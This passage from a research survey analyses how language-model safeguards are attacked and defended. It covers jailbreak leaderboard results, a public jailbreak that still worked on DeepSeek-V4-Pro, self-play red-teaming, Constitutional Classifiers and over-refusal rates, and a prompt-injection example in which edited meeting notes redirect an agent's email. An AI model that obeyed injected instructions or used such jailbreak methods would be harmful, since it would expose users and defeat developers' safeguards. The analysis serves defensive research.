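| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Sending the requests without a jailbreak would have shown little difference between these models. Even with ten tries per request, Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. When the team asked the models to label the requests as harmful or harmless, Grok labelled 359 as harmful or blocked them, and the others did so for all 360. Grok's hundreds of failures under jailbreaks therefore didn't come from classifying the plain requests as harmless.

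For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of random combinations that work. That would still be 300,000 out of 100 million. The limit is much higher for any single technique, because the team divided the random combinations about evenly among the 23 core techniques. With roughly 43 combinations each, up to about 7% of those built on one technique could work. The results set no limit for techniques outside the list.

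The expert combinations can't be added to the random ones to get a limit of 3/1,500, because the expert chose techniques expected to work. For Gemini, universal jailbreaks made up 1.8% of the random combinations and 46% of the expert ones, a share about 26 times as large, so a limit on the random rate would not have applied to the expert rate.

The zeros are slightly weaker evidence because the judge makes mistakes. Using 600 answers checked by people, Timm and colleagues estimated that the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates applied to every combination, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold. They acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted but argue that the errors don't change the ranking, which is probably right given such large gaps. However, the checked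 answers from two earlier, well-defended models contained no real successes, so the team couldn't measure how often the judge misses successes on models like those.

The leaderboard also contains no harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every plain harmful request before the model produced an answer. They may be very good at detecting harm, or they may block much of chemistry and biology, including ordinary students' questions. Finding out which would require testing them with harmless requests on the same subjects.

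The figure of over $14,000 is a lower limit on the average cost of a random search with FAR.AI's tools. A lucky attacker could pay less, and one with a better method might not need a random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every area tested. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because its jailbreaks had to work in only one area and none reached the threshold for biology on Grok 4.5.

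FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, the kind that Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the 12 defences they tested. This may explain why FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, while the UK AI Security Institute did. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI may also have tested a stronger system, though the institute couldn't verify the final version.

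### Can the leaderboard become a target?

A company that wants a better position could train its model on combinations of the 67 techniques. Like the defence trained on six of ten families in the earlier example, the model might then reach zero without becoming any harder to break by other methods. Timm and colleagues note that their method could generate millions of prompts for developing safeguards. They also gave the companies an unredacted copy of the report before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

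The first results can't show whether this will happen, because companies had no published ranking to aim at. But improvement in one area doesn't always extend to others. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they produced at least as many on the newer model as on the older one.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". In its view, a model that passes may still be insecure, while one that fails lacks protection that other companies already provide. The leaderboard is therefore less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than a general safety score would be, since attackers lose 67 easy techniques even if a company blocks them only because they are on the list.

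However, a test that sets a minimum standard can't rank the models that meet it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both already score zero, so further training on the listed techniques can't improve their scores. FAR.AI plans to revise the test as attacks and defences change, and says it withheld some attacks. It could use these to check whether a model's improvement extends beyond the published techniques.

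Other rankings provide a weaker check. In August 2026, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, also placed Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. This agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's result comes from a quirk of its own tools. But both rankings use public jailbreaks, so they could miss the same weaknesses.

### When a known attack still works

Known attacks are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe than for proving that it is safe. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. It took about 15 minutes of effort.

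Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks didn't make its answers useless. The model refused harmful requests in plain form but answered them in the attack format, so the two-by-two test would show the opposite of a learned attack format.

The old jailbreak's success is enough to show that V4-Pro's safeguards are inadequate, however poorly it represents other attacks, because anyone who finds it can use it. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model had done just as badly in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, failing on all 50 common jailbreak prompts (Fortune, 2025). If V4-Pro had resisted the old jailbreak, the reason might have been only that its developers had trained it to recognise that text. Testers should keep old attacks in the collection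 and run them first, since they take little effort and a failure may make more demanding tests unnecessary.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are public, so anyone can download and run the model. Struppek and colleagues point out that its developer can't patch copies that people already have.

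## Training and design that carry over to new attacks

An obvious way to prepare a defence for new attacks is to train it on a wider range of known ones. Many-step training did this thoroughly for image classifiers, but only for a precisely defined set of changes to the image. The prompts that Hu and colleagues generated for LLMs gave some protection against an attack outside the training data. Newer methods recombine known attacks or train an attacker alongside the defender, and a few don't rely on examples of attacks at all.

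### Recombining known skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills used in earlier ones. A single attack can combine several skills, which might include setting a request in a story and spreading it over several turns.

They analysed 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills and compressed them into a sparse dictionary, and LLMs wrote a readable description of each entry. A sparse dictionary is a list of building blocks chosen so that a few of them are enough to rebuild any item. In the usual notation,

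$$x\approx Da,$$

where $x$ is a list of numbers describing the item, each column of $D$ is a building block, and $a$ gives the amount of each block, with nearly all its entries zero. Dabas and colleagues found that the dictionary explained unseen attacks well, and explained them better as it covered more skills.

Dabas and colleagues' method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), trains models on varied combinations of these skills instead of separate attacks. Just 20 skills give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. They report that ASCoT substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while over-refusal stayed low. They also conclude that training needs to cover more skills, not just use more data.

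The improving fit is weak evidence for the hypothesis by itself, because adding entries to a dictionary can never worsen its best fit to any text. The extra entries can simply go unused. A vague entry such as "disguises the request" would also fit nearly every jailbreak but give a developer nothing to train on. The evidence would be stronger if the dictionary fit new jailbreaks much better than ordinary fiction or persuasive writing.

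A tester could build the dictionary from attacks published before a certain date and try the defence on later ones. This imitates a developer's real situation, but it mixes attacks that recombine old skills with attacks that use new ones. Suppose nine out of ten later attacks recombine old skills and the tenth uses a new one. A defence that blocks the nine 95% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time will block 86.5% on average, but an attacker who knows the tenth will succeed 90% of the time. To measure protection against a new kind of attack, the tester has to remove a skill and every attack that uses it from training.

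Published attacks may also repeat each other more than future ones will, because researchers build on each other's papers. Some attacks become possible only when models change. For example, nobody could fill a prompt with hundreds of examples of compliance until models could read prompts that long. A date split can also mislead if the model under test is newer than the cut-off, because its developer may have trained it on the "future" attacks.

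### Training against an attacker that also learns

Online training replaces the fixed collection of attacks with an attacker model that improves along with the defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one LLM play both roles, a method they call Self-RedTeam. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws a plain request from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless.
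2. The model, as attacker, rewrites it. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look dangerous.
3. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request.
4. A guard classifier judges the request and the answer. The attacker gains if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender gains otherwise.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. They also mean that a disguise no longer shows that a request is harmful.

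Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. Let $r$ be the judge's score for an answer, between −1 and 1, with a plain refusal scoring 0 and an unsafe answer scoring below 0. The attacker $\pi_A$ and defender $\pi_D$ play

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big],$$

where $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt and $y_D$ the defender's answer. Suppose they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The defender must average at least 0, because it could get 0 by refusing everything. If some prompt still brought its score below 0, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, so the game would not be in equilibrium. At equilibrium, therefore, no prompt gets an unsafe answer.

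The proof assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt. In practice, the attacker is an LLM that tends to write certain kinds of prompts and learns only from the ones it writes. If it never writes in Welsh, training can converge while harmful requests in Welsh still get past the defence. The proof also defines "safe" as whatever the judge rates safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

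In the earlier risk formulas, the training set $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ is now replaced by $q_t$, the distribution of prompts that the attacker writes in round $t$. The defender minimises its risk on $q_t$, and the coverage gap now comes from attacks that $q_t$ leaves out. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to narrow $q_t$. If role-play works on 60% of requests and translation on 50%, the attacker will put a growing share of its attempts into role-play. The defender then learns to block role-play, but it learns about translation only if the attacker still tries it occasionally.

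Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, saw this narrowing at Microsoft. They trained separate attacker and defender models with a method called GRPO, which makes several attempts at the same goal and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage $\hat A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. The attacks became less varied as training went on, and two published remedies did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this loss of variety may limit the defender's resistance to other attacks. The harmful goals came from AdvBench, which contains many near-copies, and this probably made the problem worse.

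*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also found that the attacks became less varied, though changes in their length explain part of the decline. The study used single messages, with one attacker model and one defender model, and the defender received only small updates.

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam, which trains the attacker and defender together, produces more varied attacks. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With Self-RedTeam, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, which is still a small share of the 35 in their classification.

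The formula for $\hat A_i$ also explains why these methods need a head start. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that training stalls this way unless the attacker already knows how to use six families of tactics. *MAGIC* (2026) first fine-tunes its attacker on examples, and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, fixes six categories of attack in advance. So the developers' own list of attacks still shapes what the attacker tries, even though training uses no fixed test set.

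### What online training achieved

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-14B. The middle column shows the same model after similar training on a fixed set of attacks. The first four rows give attack success rates (ASRs), and the last gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.

| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
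| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Safe prompts answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Online training did better than fixed training on three of the four attack tests and about the same on role-play (10.6% against 10.4%), with almost no increase in over-refusal. The plain requests used in training came from the same collection as the WildJailbreak test, so that test is not fully independent. Generating attacks during training took 44% to 48% more time than using fixed ones.

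The ablations don't clearly show that more varied attacks make a safer defender. Liu and colleagues' least varied attacks came from a version in which the model couldn't reason privately before writing. On Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded less often against that version than against the matching version with private reasoning on two of the four attack tests, and more often on the other two. Private reasoning mattered more for over-refusal. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B answered 52.8% of a set of disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

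Attacks that respond to the model's answers are a harder test. PAIR and AutoDAN send single messages, while X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after | Qwen2.5-14B, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 29.7%, 14.8% | 30.5%, 18.5% | 21.8%, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8%, 45.2% | 55.5%, 33.6% | 17.0%, 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88%, 62% | 88%, 80% | 76%, 66% |

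Self-RedTeam trains a model against an attacker that writes one message at a time. The protection carried over fairly well to PAIR, but X-Teaming, which attacks over several messages, still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7B model and 66% against the 14B model. This is what one would expect if the defender learns to resist only the kinds of attack its training attacker can produce.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that other researchers had released, from *MAGIC* and from an earlier method, Lifelong Safety Alignment. Their attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time against every model. Qi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to make the older ones look weak, but that is unlikely to fully explain such a high success rate.

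Their own system keeps a growing collection of attack strategies instead of training an attacker LLM, so that it doesn't forget old strategies as it learns new ones. A strategy joins the collection only if it works on a particular test model, so that model's weaknesses partly determine what the defender learns. The defender is a guard classifier, trained on harmful and harmless prompts in the same disguises. It caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average over nine static benchmarks and let through nearly 100% of ordinary harmless ones. The guard's developers tested other co-trained defences against an unfamiliar adaptive attacker, and their own guard needs the same test from someone else.

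The headline figures from these studies are not directly comparable. *Peer Pressure* put a guard in front of an unchanged model and reduced the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%. It quotes a fall from 36.5% to 2.3% for a method by Wen and colleagues, who retrained the model itself. The two studies also used different test prompts and judges, and *Peer Pressure* draws no conclusion about which method is better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) used another approach, updating both models at once and giving them goals that are not exact opposites.

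### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also start from what the defence should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of categories of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. An LLM then wrote requests and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these, applied known jailbreak techniques, and had another LLM invent further attacks. They used the results to train one guard classifier to check inputs and another to check the answer as the model writes it.

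The rules define the harm, but the training data still contains known attacks, so the classifiers could learn the surface cues of those attacks. Checking the answer partly protects against this, because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They were trying to find a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Many of the best-scoring attempts exploited the automatic grading, for example by producing very long answers, and did little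 to defeat the classifiers.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and had many more categories of permitted content. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model, and it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. However, the bounty hunters spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype and never attacked this later version.

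The evidence for the usable version came from automated tests about chemical weapons. One set contained 5,681 attempts built from techniques and alterations that were absent from the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. Across the automated tests, the classifiers cut the ASR from 86% to under 5%. This is good evidence that they protect against new alterations. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the team chose the classifiers' thresholds using its jailbreak dataset, but adjusting two thresholds can't explain a difference this large. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when the training data included more kinds of alteration, which supports Dabas and colleagues' emphasis on variety.

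### The 2026 successor

In further testing, attackers got past the 2025 design in two ways. Some scattered a request through a longer text so that no part looked harmful, and others had the model disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less accurate. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Anthropic's researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduced accuracy less.

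Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. To save computing power, their final system first uses a linear probe on the model's own activations, which checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those cases it combines the two scores,

$$z=0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}}.$$

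Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four systems that paid testers attacked. A break counts as serious if the system answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
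|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Even if the first and last systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that the last had at most one of their 14 combined breaks. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, which makes the improvement modest.

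Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. That result guarantees little, because the third system's paid testers also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI for attacking various versions, which is more outside testing than most defences receive.

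A system can have a low refusal rate across all traffic but a high one in a particular subject. If 1% of conversations are about chemistry and all the refusals fall there, refusing 0.05% of all conversations means refusing 5% of those about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues did find a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which could mean the probe responds partly to the subject.

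### Training on the model's own confidence

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, used no examples of attacks and no labels. They had noticed that models are usually more certain of their words when they refuse than when they give a harmful answer. They measured this with entropy, which is low when one next token is much more likely than the rest. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens, the average is

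$$\bar H(o\mid q)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).$$

Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL) has the model write four answers to each of about 15,000 prompts and rewards those with low entropy, comparing the answers within each group as GRPO does. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average entropy was 0.651 for safe answers and 1.016 for harmful ones.

The two groups overlap a good deal. Shen and colleagues report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.476 for this model, which is the largest difference between the shares of safe and harmful answers that fall below any one cut-off. If half the answers were safe and half harmful, the best cut-off would classify about 74% of them correctly, compared with 65% for Llama-3.2-3B. The signal still matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, training with random rewards left the share of blocked attacks almost unchanged (84.3% before and 85.2% after), while rewarding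 high entropy reduced it to 72.1% and SIRL raised it to 99.1%.

Qwen2.5-7B trained with SIRL blocked over 99% of attempts for 19 of 20 attack methods, and over 90% for the last, a random search for effective text. SIRL didn't train on any of these attacks, so memorising their format can't explain the result. This is an advantage over methods that train and test on the same attack families.

The list was not a very hard test, though. Shen and colleagues mostly generated the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and reused them on the other models. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B blocked 82.8% of them and Llama-3.2-3B blocked 95.6%. When Shen and colleagues ran the random search directly against each trained model, it succeeded on 11% to 29% of requests on the Qwen models but never on the Llama models.

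Even a perfect record on 20 attacks would be weak evidence about new kinds of attack. The 20 were not a random sample of all attack methods, but even if they had been, one failure in 20 would put the 95% upper limit on the share of methods that get through at about 22%. Several of the 20 are also similar to each other, including five role-play templates and two changes of tense. Shen and colleagues group them into four categories. If each category counts as one independent trial, four successes out of four put the upper limit on the failure rate at 53%. Testing 100 requests with each method makes the result for that method more precise but doesn't add any new methods.

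SIRL could also make a model refuse too much. The reward does not depend on whether a request is harmful, so confidently refusing a harmless request is rewarded as much as confidently refusing a dangerous one. Shen and colleagues saw the model start to refuse harmless questions as training continued, so they stopped after 30 steps. At that point its maths and coding scores were at least as good as before, but maths and coding problems rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are a poor test for the kind of over-refusal that XSTest measures.

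### Repairing a defence after a break

All these methods will miss some attacks, so it matters how quickly a developer can learn from the misses. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that an attacker learns from every failed attempt while most defences stay the same. In its tests on HarmBench, a guard that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted. The paper proposes a defence that retains what it learns from the attacks it is exposed to.

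Such a defence can easily learn from attacks it has blocked, but those are the attacks it least needs to learn from. Learning from a successful attack is harder because a person or system must first detect that it succeeded. A bounty programme helps because its participants report their successful attacks, which a criminal would not do.

Developers also need to repair breaks quickly. Testers took 30 hours to find the one serious break in Anthropic's final system. If each repair takes a week, someone working full time could have the next break ready before the repair arrives. Rapid patching would be more useful if each repair blocked a whole family of attacks. In the past-tense experiment, fine-tuning did this for a family the developer already knew, but it also increased over-refusal. The redesign of Constitutional Classifiers went further by changing what information the classifier received,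 but it took about a year. There is still no good evidence that quick repairs keep up with a determined attacker.

### Limiting what an agent can do

AgentDojo's tool filter protects an agent from prompt injection by limiting its choice of tools. Debenedetti, who led the work on AgentDojo, and other colleagues proposed a more elaborate system of restrictions, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it divides the work between two LLMs and an ordinary program:

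1. A planning LLM sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. A second LLM reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. It can't call tools or give instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

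Suppose a user asks the agent to email a sales report to the person named in some meeting notes, which an attacker has edited. If the attacker added an instruction to delete files, nothing happens, because the plan has no step for deleting files. If the attacker replaced the colleague's address with their own, the plan is still correct but the report would go to the attacker, so separating the two LLMs is not enough. The labels can catch this, since the attacker isn't among the people allowed to read the report.

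This protection doesn't depend on the wording of the injection. The developer doesn't train any part of the system on attacks, so there is no gap between attack families the defence has learned and ones it hasn't. The remaining risk is in the policies and the interpreter. For example, a policy that lets anyone read the sales report also lets the attacker read it.

The restrictions also make the agent less useful. A user can't ask it to do whatever an email says, because the planner has to write the steps before anything reads the email. Someone must also write the policies, and strict ones will block legitimate actions, much as a guard classifier over-refuses. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this language still has features that make it hard to check a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information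 flows. For example, an error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value can reveal something about the secret. *CaMeLoT* adds formal checks that run before the plan does.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test their adaptive attacks on designs like CaMeL. Some harm is also outside CaMeL's scope. If an attacker changes the time of a meeting in the notes, the agent may put the wrong time in the user's calendar, because this follows the plan and the permissions allow it. An injected falsehood can also end up in a summary.

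CaMeL also does not defend against jailbreaks as such, because it treats the user's request as trusted. When the user is the attacker and the harm is the text itself, there may be no tool call to deny, so the developer still needs a model or classifier that can recognise harmful text.
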